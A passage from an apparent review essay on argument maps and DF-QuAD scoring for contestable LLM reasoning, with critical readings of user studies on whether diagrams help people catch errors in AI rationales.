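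The rule first combines the claims on each side. For supporters with strengths v1, v2 and so on, the combined strength is 1 − (1 − v1) × (1 − v2) × ..., and attackers combine in the same way. Two supporters at 0.5 therefore make 0.75. If b is the claim's base score, s the combined support and a the combined attack, the final score is:

```
if s is larger:   b + (1 − b) × (s − a)
if a is larger:   b − b × (a − s)
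if they are equal: b
```

Suppose the claim "Ending such a model harms no one" has a base score of 0.5. One supporting argument, "A model whose memory is wiped has no future to lose", has a strength of 0.8. One attacking argument, "Losing the model could harm the people who rely on it", has a strength of 0.6. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.2, so the claim scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. A system that accepts any claim scoring above 0.5 would label this one true.

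Objections further down the graph work the same way. If the amnesia objection attacks the supporter with a strength of 0.5, the supporter falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The attack on the claim is now stronger than the support by 0.2, and the claim drops to 0.40.

The supporter in this example has two premises in one box because a standard QBAF has no bracket to group co-premises. If claims 1 and 2 of the memory-wipe argument had separate boxes at 0.9 each, their combined strength would be 0.99. A reader who rejected claim 2 and set it to 0 would still see support of 0.9 from claim 1, even though claim 1 supports nothing by itself. Merging the premises avoids this problem, but the reader then has to score them together.

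Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that one attacker at full strength brings the attackers' combined strength to 1, however strong the others are. If a reader raises one objection to 100%, changing the other objections to the same claim therefore has no effect.

### Counting the same objection twice

Now suppose the model adds a second attacker, "People who depend on the model would be worse off without it", also at 0.6. This is the first objection in different words, but the rule treats it as new:

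| Attackers | Combined support | Combined attack | Claim's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objection once | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | True |
| The objection and its rewording | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.48 | False |

The verdict changes although nobody has raised a new objection.

Several objections should sometimes weaken a claim more than one would. Rago, Toni and colleagues use the example of choosing between automatic and user-controlled ventilation for a building. One reason for the automatic system is that elderly occupants need simpler settings. There are three objections to this reason: user controls are fairly simple, elderly people who struggle will probably have carers, and the building is for young professionals. If every base score is 0.5, DF-QuAD lowers the reason's strength to about 0.06. This seems fair because each objection makes a separate point, but DF-QuAD would give the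 same result if one objection were written three times.

Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues argue in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* that a reworded argument should count once, and a partly similar one only for what it adds. They accept that repetition can win debates, but they think the owner of a debating site would want scores that are hard to inflate by repeating an argument under several names. Merging similar arguments into one box would be too crude, because an objection to one may not apply to the other. In an online debate they quote, two people reason from the fact that nobody has yet escaped death. The reply that a probability approaching zero still isn't zero answers one of them but not clearly the other.

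*A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David) describes rules that adjust attackers' strengths for similarity before combining them. DF-QuAD has no such step, so a person or another program has to spot repeated objections. This matters with language models because a model told to produce four objections to a claim that has only two good ones may well reword those two.

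### What the numbers mean

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) describes a base score as initial "credence in, or importance of," an argument. Credence and importance can differ a lot. For example, "The company can restart the model at any time" may be certainly true and still be a weak reason to think that ending the model is harmless. A reader who sees 0.8 beside that argument needs to know which of the two the score measures before deciding whether to change it.

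Some versions separate a claim's truth from its relevance by giving each line its own weight. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) focuses on changing these weights. This would suit a reader who objects to an inference, since they could reduce the weight of the line from a claim to the conclusion without changing the claim's score.

The final score isn't a probability either. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, apply a similar method to labelling industrial data and call its results "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". The score also depends on the rule used to calculate it. Under the quadratic energy rule, the worked example scores 0.52 instead of 0.60, and 0.43 instead of 0.48 when the objection appears twice.

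Akhtar and Freeman note that the framework doesn't supply the base scores, so somebody has to assign them. According to *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026), earlier projects based them on experts' judgments, fixed criteria, film critics' votes or users' preferences. When a language model writes the arguments, a language model usually scores them too. *ARGORA* (2026), for example, averages ratings for relevance, evidence and logic. According to the paper, human ratings would be preferable but impractical at that scale.

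### Argumentative language models

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (presented at AAAI 2025), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had a language model build the graph but used DF-QuAD to determine the verdict. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. The system then uses a separate prompt to get a confidence in each argument, from 0% to 100%. In a deeper version, each argument gets its own supporter and attacker, making six arguments. The system classifies the claim as true if its final score is above 0.5.

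The scoring prompt instructs the model to give each argument a single score that reflects both how well the argument supports or refutes the claim and whether it is accurate.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares asking a model for its confidence with three methods that estimate uncertainty from how much the model's answers vary when it generates several. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and graph, asking directly was either the best method or not significantly worse than the best. The models were small, and Zhou and colleagues ran each test once.

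Freedman and colleagues tested their system on 500 claims from each of three datasets, half of them true. The results below, in percentages of correct verdicts, are for graphs with one argument on each side:

| Claims | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model sets the claim's base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
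| Questions with several implicit steps | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the method performs about as well as chain of thought, but this is true only in the last column of the table, where the model rates the claim itself as well as the arguments. When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so that its final score depends only on the arguments, accuracy falls by 7 to 9 points.

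Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the claim's starting score, for which the graph gives no reasons. In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument has a score of 0.85, the attacking argument has 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments raised it by only about 0.04. The graph is faithful in that the verdict follows from its numbers, but it doesn't show why the model assigned them.

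A test with a newer model gave a similar result. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of debates, from Supreme Court cases to Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The model got 74.4% right when it answered directly. With the method of Freedman and colleagues and a neutral starting score, it got 65.7% right with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

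Han and colleagues then redesigned the method for debates. Their version generates arguments from each speaker's point of view, scores claims and lines separately, and takes the starting score from a second model. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone. With a neutral starting score, it was right 74.8% of the time, barely better than a direct answer. The graph helped most when the second model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its mistakes but introduced 33 new ones.

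In one of their comparisons, the arithmetic did beat a language model that read the same graph, with all its numbers, and gave its own verdict. The model's accuracy was 75.1%. But all these figures measure how well the methods predict who won, and the winner doesn't always have the better argument.

Training can improve the base scores. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train a model to assign base scores that lead to correct verdicts, with an optional penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. The penalty doesn't stop an argument from counting twice when it is paraphrased. However, their system returns "uncertain" when a claim's score is near the middle. If that range were 0.35 to 0.65, for example, the verdict in the worked example would be "uncertain" both before and after the repeated objection.

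### Contesting a verdict

For Freedman and colleagues, a method is contestable if a reader's changes affect the conclusion in a predictable direction. They define this with two conditions:

1. Raising the base score of a claim on the conclusion's side never lowers the conclusion's score, and raising one on the opposing side never increases it.
2. Adding a claim on the conclusion's side never lowers the conclusion's score, and adding one on the opposing side never increases it.

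A claim is on the conclusion's side if an even number of attacks lie between them, so a rebuttal to an objection is on the conclusion's side. DF-QuAD meets both conditions, whereas someone who argues with a chatbot in prose has no guarantee about how it will respond.

In the paper's example, the system wrongly rejects a claim because of an objection that has a strength of 0.9 but rests on a fallacy. A user lowers the strength to 0.5, and the verdict changes to true. A user could just as easily flip a correct verdict by wrongly lowering the strength of a good objection. The conditions guarantee the direction of a change, but not that it is an improvement. They also allow for no change at all, for example when another objection is already at full strength.

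Readers may also adjust the numbers until they get the answer they wanted. Rago, Toni and colleagues suggested using DF-QuAD to recommend changes when its results clash with a user's intuition, since the graph may be missing information. That is sometimes the reason for the clash, but the user's intuition can also be wrong.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website. Users enter a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030" and get a graph with a confidence slider on each argument and buttons for adding supporting and attacking arguments. They can also type new information into a chat, which the system can turn into arguments, or upload PDFs for the model to draw on. In the settings, they can choose among three scoring rules and allow up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. Dejl and colleagues limit generated graphs to two layers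 to avoid overloading users. The system handles only yes-or-no questions, and the paper reports no user study.

An edit in this app fixes one answer, but the model may repeat the mistake in the next. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this by building general graphs from policy documents, such as clinical guidelines for treating glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For each patient, the system keeps only the arguments whose conditions apply. A correction to the general graph therefore applies to every later patient who meets the same conditions. In a case study, contesting a single case substantially improved the system's performance. A mistaken correction would also affect later patients, so it matters more who is allowed to make corrections.

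### Glassbox

Glassbox, the chat system of Nowak and colleagues, extends this approach to open-ended questions. It can draw four kinds of map:

| Kind of map | What it contains | Can users edit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Logical formulas linked by named rules of inference | No |
| Toulmin | Claim, grounds, warrant, backing and rebuttal | No |
| QBAF | Claims with confidences, joined by support and attack | Yes |
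| Bayesian | Claims with prior probabilities and the steps derived from them | Yes |

In automatic mode, the system picks one of these, or none, and gives its reason.

The system pauses partway through writing an answer so that other language models can judge each map. Each judge votes to pass or fail the map on syntax, validity, readability, contrastivity, completeness and calibration. If the map doesn't win a majority, the original model repairs it using the judges' comments, and they vote again. The medium setting uses three judges and allows up to two repairs, while the highest setting uses seven judges and allows up to three repairs. The system still shows a map that fails after its last repair, but users can read every vote and comment.

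They can also see the rejected drafts, which is useful if a repair has tidied away a real fault in the reasoning.

Nowak and colleagues demonstrate the system with a researcher who asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper this month. Two of the three judges reject the first map because its two supporting claims aren't connected to the conclusion, leaving only the attacks. An ordinary program could catch this fault. The repaired map gives accepting the request a score of 40%. The researcher thinks the model has underestimated how much time is available and raises that claim's strength from 0.60 to 0.90, which raises the conclusion's score to 52%.

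So far only the arithmetic has changed. The researcher then submits the edit with a note, and the model has to adopt the change or justify keeping its original map. It adopts the change, drops an objection about other commitments that the note had dealt with, and draws a new map with a score of 63%. Nowak and colleagues attribute the whole rise from 40% to 63% to correcting one assumption, but almost half of it came from the model's redrawing. One demonstration can't show whether the model was right to redraw the map or simply deferred to the user.

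To check whether drawing maps makes answers worse, Nowak and colleagues turned the judges off and compared each kind of map with chain of thought. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, HLE-MC consists of expert-level multiple-choice questions, and StrategyQA has questions whose reasoning steps are left implicit. The figures are percentages of correct answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, with the number of questions in brackets:

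| Format | DeepSeek, HellaSwag (1,000) | DeepSeek, HLE-MC (563) | DeepSeek, StrategyQA (682) | Claude, HellaSwag (1,000) | Claude, HLE-MC (563) | Claude, StrategyQA (682) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.0 | 20.2 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 25.6 | 84.6 |
| Propositional map | 88.0 | 18.3 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 26.5 | 84.3 |
| Toulmin map | 90.9 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 86.0 | 25.6 | 83.7 |
| QBAF | 91.4 | 19.7 | 79.5 | 86.2 | 26.6 | 82.8 |
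| Bayesian map | 86.5 | 16.2 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 28.6 | 84.3 |
| Automatic choice | 89.8 | 18.3 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 26.3 | 83.6 |

Nowak and colleagues find no systematic loss of accuracy, which is a fair summary of the table as a whole. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. For instance, Claude's 3-point gain with Bayesian maps on HLE-MC amounts to 17 questions.

The exceptions are DeepSeek's drops of about 5 points on StrategyQA with Toulmin maps and QBAFs. The drop with QBAFs amounts to about 35 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. StrategyQA answers often depend on a combination of facts, which a QBAF can't show. But this can't fully explain the drops, because Toulmin maps do join grounds to a warrant, and Claude lost less than 2 points with either kind of map. Someone using DeepSeek for such questions would do better with a propositional or Bayesian map.

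Because the judges were turned off, these results don't show whether judging and repair improve anything. Until someone compares the judges' verdicts with people's, a pass means only that most of the models on the panel approved.

The table also shows how often the model is right, not how well readers notice when it is wrong. No study has yet shown that people catch more errors with Glassbox, and the planned study with planted errors would be the first to test this. Giving one group the same maps without numbers could help show whether a precise score such as 52% helps readers see which claims matter or makes a guess look like a measurement.

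## Experiments comparing diagrams of AI reasoning with text

Two experiments have tested whether people catch more mistakes in AI reasoning when it is shown as a diagram than as text. In one, argument maps made people less likely to accept wrong answers to puzzles written in words, but worse at puzzles made of pictures. In the other, students checking school mathematics did best with a diagram, but text with colours, a summary and buttons for moving through the steps produced more than half of the same improvement over plain text.

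### How Graphionale draws a map

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues report an experiment with 204 people that used both kinds of puzzle. Their system takes a question and an answer, and a language model (GPT-5.4) writes a new argument map leading to that answer rather than mapping an existing text. Each box has to hold one claim, and the prompt tells the model to remove any box that isn't needed for a logical step. Lines show support or objection. A pilot study used an earlier prompt that allowed only support.

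One puzzle is to work out when someone could have gone to the park, given a timetable of what else they did that day, such as walking from 5am to 6am and driving from 6am to 7am. The map uses these clues to rule out times until one is left. Each rejected time has its own box, shown as an objection to the conclusion, and the clue that rules it out is shown as an objection to that box. The clue is therefore a rebuttal, and a reader has to follow two objections in a row to see that it supports the answer. As in the pilot study, each co-premise has a separate line.

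Another prompt shortens the sentences. For example, the claim that choices 0, 3 and 7 are ruled out because their size doesn't match becomes "choices 0,3,7", "eliminated by" and "size mismatch". Readers can hover over the box to see the full version. Wang and colleagues added this step because ten people who tried an early prototype found it wordy, with many boxes that felt like "reading the text again".

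Shortening claims is riskier in philosophy. Claim 2 of the memory-wipe argument, that a being with no lasting memory has no future to lose, might be shortened to "no memory", "means" and "no future". This drops the word "lasting", and whether an AI model has a lasting memory is one of the things in dispute.

To make the text version, a further prompt turns the finished map into prose, with headings for the conclusion and the main intermediate steps, bullet points for the premises, and words such as "however" to mark objections. Both groups in the experiment therefore got the same argument with the same mistakes. If a model had written the map and the prose separately, one might have contained better reasoning.

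The text is also a demanding comparison, because bullet points under headings are close to the indented outline that Dwyer and colleagues suspected would work as well as a map. The maps had extra help from coloured lines, shortened wording, and branches that readers could open and close. The experiment compares maps with all these features to well-organised text, so it can't show how much the boxes and lines contributed.

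### Maps that argue for wrong answers

Before the experiment, two coders examined 180 maps, 30 for each of six kinds of puzzle. Three kinds were verbal and involved finding a free time in a schedule, ordering seven objects from clues, or tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. The other three were visual and were versions of Raven's matrices, a format used in IQ tests, in which the solver picks the picture that completes a grid. For each kind, the model argued for the right answer 20 times and for a randomly chosen wrong answer 10 times.

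| Fault | Maps for right answers (120) | Maps for wrong answers (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 15 | – |
| Claims about fine visual details that nobody could verify | 10 | – |
| Missing evidence, such as a clue left out | Almost none | 10 |
| False or invented evidence | Almost none | 26 |
| A conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence | Almost none | 30 |

The coders agreed closely, with a chance-corrected score of 0.94. They found structural faults in only five maps, all of which had too many lines. Wang and colleagues revised the prompts as the coders found problems, and these figures are for the final version.

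Conclusions that didn't follow were most common in the verbal puzzles, and invented evidence was most common in the visual ones. A false premise looks the same on a map as a true one, so maps would probably expose more of the mistakes in the verbal puzzles than in the visual ones.

The mistakes were also staged, because the model had to defend an answer chosen by someone else. To argue that an object is third when the clues put it fifth, the model has to reason incorrectly or make something up. A model that makes a mistake on its own may leave fewer signs of it. For example, it could misread one clue and reason correctly from there.

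### Verbal puzzles

Wang and colleagues recruited people in the United States online and randomly assigned each person to verbal or visual puzzles, and to maps or text. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's rationale, and then gave a final answer. Five of the 15 rationales supported a wrong answer. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the maze studies suggest that such payments reduce over-trust by themselves.

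The table shows how map readers differed from text readers, in percentage points. "Not significant" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | All verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust: accepting a wrong answer | −14 | −20 | About +11 (not significant) |
| Under-trust: rejecting a right answer | About +3 (not significant) | – | +19 |
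| Error correction: reaching the right answer despite a wrong rationale | +13 | +18 | −23 |
| Appropriate trust: accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | About +3 (not significant) | +6 (not significant) | −17 |

(The paper doesn't state the figures marked "about", but they follow from the statistics it does report.)

On verbal puzzles, readers given maps accepted fewer wrong answers (over-trust) and more often found the right answer themselves (error correction). The effect is fairly small in practice. Each person saw five wrong rationales, so a drop of 14 percentage points means about 0.7 fewer wrong answers accepted per person. The evidence is stronger for the hard puzzles (p = 0.002 for both over-trust and error correction) than for all the puzzles together (p = 0.033 and 0.040, respectively).

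Overall judgement hardly improved. The measure of appropriate trust covers all 15 puzzles, and most of the rationales were correct, so a slight rise in unjustified rejections cancels much of the benefit. Even on the hard puzzles, the 6-point gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

Whether less over-trust is worth more under-trust depends on how often the AI is wrong, which was a third of the time in the experiment. If it were wrong once in 20 answers, and the changes in over-trust and under-trust on verbal puzzles were both real, the maps would prevent fewer than one mistaken acceptance and cause two or three mistaken rejections in every 100 answers. The rise in under-trust may be due to chance, so this is a reason to measure it properly rather than avoid maps. Still, false alarms matter more when maps are used to check a very reliable model than these headline results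 suggest.

Wang and colleagues conclude that maps help only with hard puzzles. That would fit the maze experiments, where showing the AI's route clearly reduced over-trust only on the largest maze. But each person in Wang's study saw just one easy puzzle with a wrong rationale, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit on easy puzzles. Its test of whether difficulty changed the maps' effect on appropriate trust was also inconclusive (p = 0.068).

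The maps helped people, but those people didn't like them much. On seven-point scales, map readers rated their satisfaction about 0.8 points lower, usability 0.7 lower and how much they had learned 0.8 lower. They also rated the task about 0.5 points more demanding, although it took them no longer.

Some of this dislike may have arisen because the maps exposed bad reasoning. Nearly a quarter of these readers tied their confidence in the design to whether the AI had reasoned correctly. One complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". A bad argument ought to be hard to follow, and a smoother presentation might have been rated higher because it hid the error. Others complained about too many branches, which is a fault of the map itself.

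### Picture puzzles

Map readers did worse than text readers on visual puzzles but liked the experience more. They gave scores about 0.7 points higher for satisfaction and helpfulness and one point higher for engagement, even though they found the task more demanding. They averaged 28 seconds per puzzle, compared with 37 for text readers.

Appropriate trust fell by 17 points, mostly because people rejected more right answers. Ten of the 15 rationales were right, so the 19-point rise in under-trust accounts for about 12 of those points. The rest comes from a rise in over-trust, but the size of that rise is uncertain because each person saw only five wrong rationales.

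Wang and colleagues write that the risk of a diagram giving flawed reasoning "unwarranted credibility" was realised in these puzzles. That may be partly true, if the rise in over-trust is real, but it doesn't explain why people rejected sound rationales.

The error-correction results show the same pattern. When the AI was wrong, map readers reached the right answer 23 points less often than text readers, but they followed the AI's wrong answer only about 11 points more often. The rest of the gap must have come from map readers who settled on a different wrong answer. These readers were failing to solve the puzzle with the map more than they were being misled by it.

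The other part of the paper's interpretation is more convincing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps made people feel they understood, and that this feeling replaced checking, much like the illusion of explanatory depth. People who finish sooner, give worse answers and report being more satisfied do seem to have overestimated their understanding. The illusion would then be about their own grasp of the puzzle, and it could lead them to reject a good rationale as easily as to accept a bad one.

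Wang and colleagues say the maps hurt because they didn't fit the task. The evidence is in the picture, but the map consists of abstract claims about the picture, so readers have to keep the grid in mind while reading the boxes. This can't be the whole explanation, because text readers had the same problem. More than a quarter of those who commented on the text version also asked for markings on the picture.

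The shortened wording may also be to blame. Text readers saw a full sentence, such as "the shapes on the left cycle through medium, small and large", while map readers saw something like "left size: M-S-L cycle" and had to hover over the box to see the full sentence. If they were working quickly, many may never have read it. This is a guess, but a map with full sentences in its boxes would test it.

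A different diagram could work better for such puzzles. In the maze experiments, people did well with a route drawn directly on the maze, and Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for pictures. They don't claim that diagrams in general are bad for visual reasoning.

### Do maps help people who like to think?

Before the puzzles, participants answered four questions about whether they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In an exploratory analysis, Wang and colleagues divided participants at the midpoint of the scale. On verbal puzzles, the maps reduced over-trust by about 20 points among high scorers and made no reliable difference among low scorers. The researchers suggest that maps work only for readers willing to put in the effort.

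In another analysis, which used the full range of scores, the more people enjoyed thinking, the more the maps reduced their over-trust and increased their under-trust. Need for cognition made no significant difference to the maps' effect on appropriate trust. So the maps may have made keen thinkers more suspicious in general, without making them better at telling good rationales from bad ones.

Splitting people into groups after the fact often produces patterns that later studies can't reproduce. If later studies do reproduce this one, it would weaken the case for using maps to protect casual readers, who probably need the most protection.

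### School mathematics with planted errors

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check AI solutions to word problems written for schoolchildren. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, said whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the wrong step.

One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The diagram for a problem like this has boxes for quantities and lines for operations. It would join "10 tiles" and "6 inches" to "60 inches", convert that to 5 feet, do the same for the length, and multiply to get 50 square feet. The diagram maps a calculation. No box supports another the way a premise supports a conclusion, and there are no objections.

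The other formats were ordinary text, interactive text, and lines of simplified computer code. All three interactive formats had a panel summarising the problem and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. They also had playback buttons, and the interactive text and the graph appeared one step at a time.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
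| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The graph scored 12 percentage points higher than plain text on judging solutions, and interactive text, which has no diagram, scored 7 points higher. The remaining 5 points, or half a solution out of ten, could be due to the diagram, but the difference between the graph and interactive text wasn't statistically significant. All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text (p = 0.003 for the graph, 0.023 for code and 0.047 for interactive text).

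The pattern is similar for finding the wrong step, where the graph beat plain text by 19 points and interactive text beat plain text by 13. The graph might well help more than interactive text, since it came first on every measure, but the experiment was too small to establish this. The graph also had some text beneath it, so students who used it weren't relying on boxes and lines alone.

Zhou and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 13.12, for overall differences between formats in accuracy, in finding the wrong step, and in time. Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce the same figure, so somebody probably copied it by mistake. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own figures, and none shows a significant difference in time.

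The choice of solutions is a bigger problem. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, each of a different type. A student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's average. A format could therefore raise scores just by making students more inclined to mark solutions as wrong.

The experiment hardly measured false alarms. With about 30 students in each group and one correct solution per student, it couldn't reliably show whether the graph led people to reject correct work. Zhou and colleagues say that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions and tired the students out, but they could have kept it short by planting fewer types of error. Appropriate reliance includes accepting correct reasoning, so the experiment tested only half of their conclusion that interactive formats lead to more appropriate reliance.

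Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because the solutions had between four and seven steps and a student who distrusted every solution would seldom identify the faulty step by luck. Students with interactive formats do seem to have found more of the mistakes. The practical lesson for tool builders is to add the summary, the colours and the step controls before putting effort into drawing a graph.

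### Liking a diagram and judging well with it

The students who checked school mathematics rated the graph highest for helping them follow the solution and spot errors, and they also performed best with it. Ratings were a much worse guide to performance in Graphionale, where people disliked the format that helped them and liked the other. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a similar mismatch among six reasoning formats.

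*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared long chains of thought with two interactive diagrams of them. Eighteen people used all three formats, and 17 preferred a diagram. One participant called the raw text "a book without chapters". Participants found the diagrams easier and summarized the model's strategy somewhat better when using them, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 instead of 1.

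But the diagrams made no clear difference to how well people could judge whether the final answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with plain text, compared with 17 and 16 for the two diagrams. The problems were easy enough that most people could work out the answers themselves, which left little room for improvement.

The formats in this experiment also differed in content. For the diagrams, a language model had divided the chain of thought into phases and summarised each one, while the text readers got the raw output. Adding headings and summaries to the text might have helped just as much. The diagrams are also closer to flow charts than to argument maps, because they show the order of events, such as defining the problem, trying a solution and checking it. Felder and colleagues had started with a third design, made of boxes joined by lines, but dropped it after four experts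 tried it. In long chains of thought, the lines crossed and readers had to hunt for the next box.

A diagram that people like can make them too trusting. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) describes a tool that helps people query a database of linked facts. Participants' favourite feature was a diagram of what the model was doing at each step, but it tended to convince them that the model always performed these steps accurately. A tidy argument map might have the same effect, though this diagram showed a process and not an argument.

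People don't always prefer the diagram either. *GnnXemplar* (2025) showed 60 people explanations of an AI system's classifications, each as text and as a network diagram with the same content. Forty-five chose text more often. The survey measured only preference, so it doesn't show which version would have helped them judge the classifications.

Despite such mixed results, some researchers treat the advantage of diagrams as settled. *GraphTide* (2026) reports a 12-person study of diagrams for difficult texts. It did not compare them with plain text, on the grounds that earlier work had already shown a substantial benefit. Nowak and colleagues cite one of the Galway papers as showing that argument maps improve comprehension, but in those experiments maps improved recall but not comprehension.

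Developers usually learn what users like before they learn what helps them, because asking for ratings is much easier than testing users with planted errors. A team relying only on ratings would have removed the maps from the verbal puzzles in Graphionale and kept them for the pictures.

### From puzzles to philosophy

The mistakes in Graphionale and in the school mathematics all concerned questions with one right answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning often involves ambiguity and conflicting values, and may not break down into separate steps. How far their results apply to an argument like the memory-wipe one depends on which part the reader is checking.

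Checking whether a conclusion follows is the task most like a logic puzzle. The clues in a puzzle are assumed to be true, so the reader only has to see whether they lead to the answer. Checking whether claims 1 and 2 lead to the conclusion is much the same, so it is reasonable to expect a map to help a little, as it did with the hard verbal puzzles.

Even spotting an omission is harder in philosophy. When a rationale in Graphionale left out a clue, the reader could find it by comparing the map with the puzzle, which listed all the clues. The memory-wipe argument doesn't come with a list of the premises it needs, so the reader has to notice the missing one unaided.

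Judging claim 2 is more like solving one of the picture puzzles. Its truth depends on what it means to have a future and what we should say about people with amnesia, which are questions outside the map. Another box can state a view about amnesia, but the reader still has to think about the case. If short labels encouraged people to look less carefully at the pictures, they might also lead readers to think less carefully about cases. No experiment has tested this, and words may not pose the same difficulty as pictures.

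An objection on one of these maps is also conclusive, because a clue in a logic puzzle rules out an option completely. Philosophical objections usually just make a claim less plausible, and readers disagree about how much less. Experience with the puzzle maps wouldn't prepare readers to judge how much an objection weakens a claim.

Researchers can also measure over-trust and under-trust only when they know which answers are right. They couldn't score a reader for accepting or rejecting the view that deletion harms no one, but they could score whether the reader finds a planted flaw in the argument for it. They could take philosophical arguments that experts consider well constructed and, in half of them, remove a necessary premise or switch the meaning of a word. Readers would get a map, an outline or ordinary prose with the same content. They would say whether the argument has a flaw and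 where, and separately give their own view of the conclusion.

Such an experiment would need as many sound arguments as flawed ones, because readers who have been told to look for problems can raise false alarms about almost any step in a philosophical argument. It should also include flaws that don't appear on the map, such as an objection missing from the model's reasoning, since readers of real AI answers will face those too.

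## Experiments on written explanations that inform or only persuade

An argument map shows how claims connect and can give objections their own boxes. A writer can do both without a diagram, by breaking reasoning into labelled steps or setting out the case against an answer below the case for it, and several experiments have tested such texts. Splitting solutions into subproblems did not help students find mistakes. Adding arguments against an answer made people warier of it, but it is less clear that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

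### One solution in six formats

Lim and colleagues had 50 university students check AI solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. GPT-5 wrote a solution to each problem in six text formats, with a different prompt for each format, and the researchers kept 27 problems that it had solved correctly in all six.

The simplest format with visible reasoning was a plain chain of thought. Another format divided the problem into subproblems and answered them in order. For example, if Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, the question of how many they have together becomes "How many apples does Anna have?" (7) and then "How many apples do they have together?" (12). The remaining formats were a direct answer, the majority answer from five separate chains of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a solution based on a general template for that problem type.

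The researchers then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Each student checked one problem in all six formats, with errors in some versions and not in others. For each version, the student named the faulty step or chose "No error" or "I cannot determine". At the end, students voted for the format that made errors easiest to locate, though ten saw no difference.

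| Format | Flawed solutions flagged | Right step, when the student named one | False alarms | Votes as best for locating errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 4 |
| Chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 10 |
| Majority of five chains | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 2 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 5 |
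| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 13 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 6 |

Students flagged more than nine in ten flawed solutions in every format, so the formats differed mainly in how well students located errors and how often they raised false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that a simple chain of thought supports checking best. The evidence for this is fairly good when the chain of thought is compared with a plan or a template. Students who named a step picked the wrong one almost half the time with those two formats, but only one student did so with the chain of thought.

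The case against subproblems is much weaker. Students misplaced two errors with subproblems and one with the chain of thought. The false alarm rates were 20.8% with subproblems and 7.7% with the chain of thought, which amounts to five judgements and two. If the formats were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. Answering "I cannot determine" about a sound solution also counted as a false alarm, although a student who is confused by a solution hasn't claimed that it contains an error.

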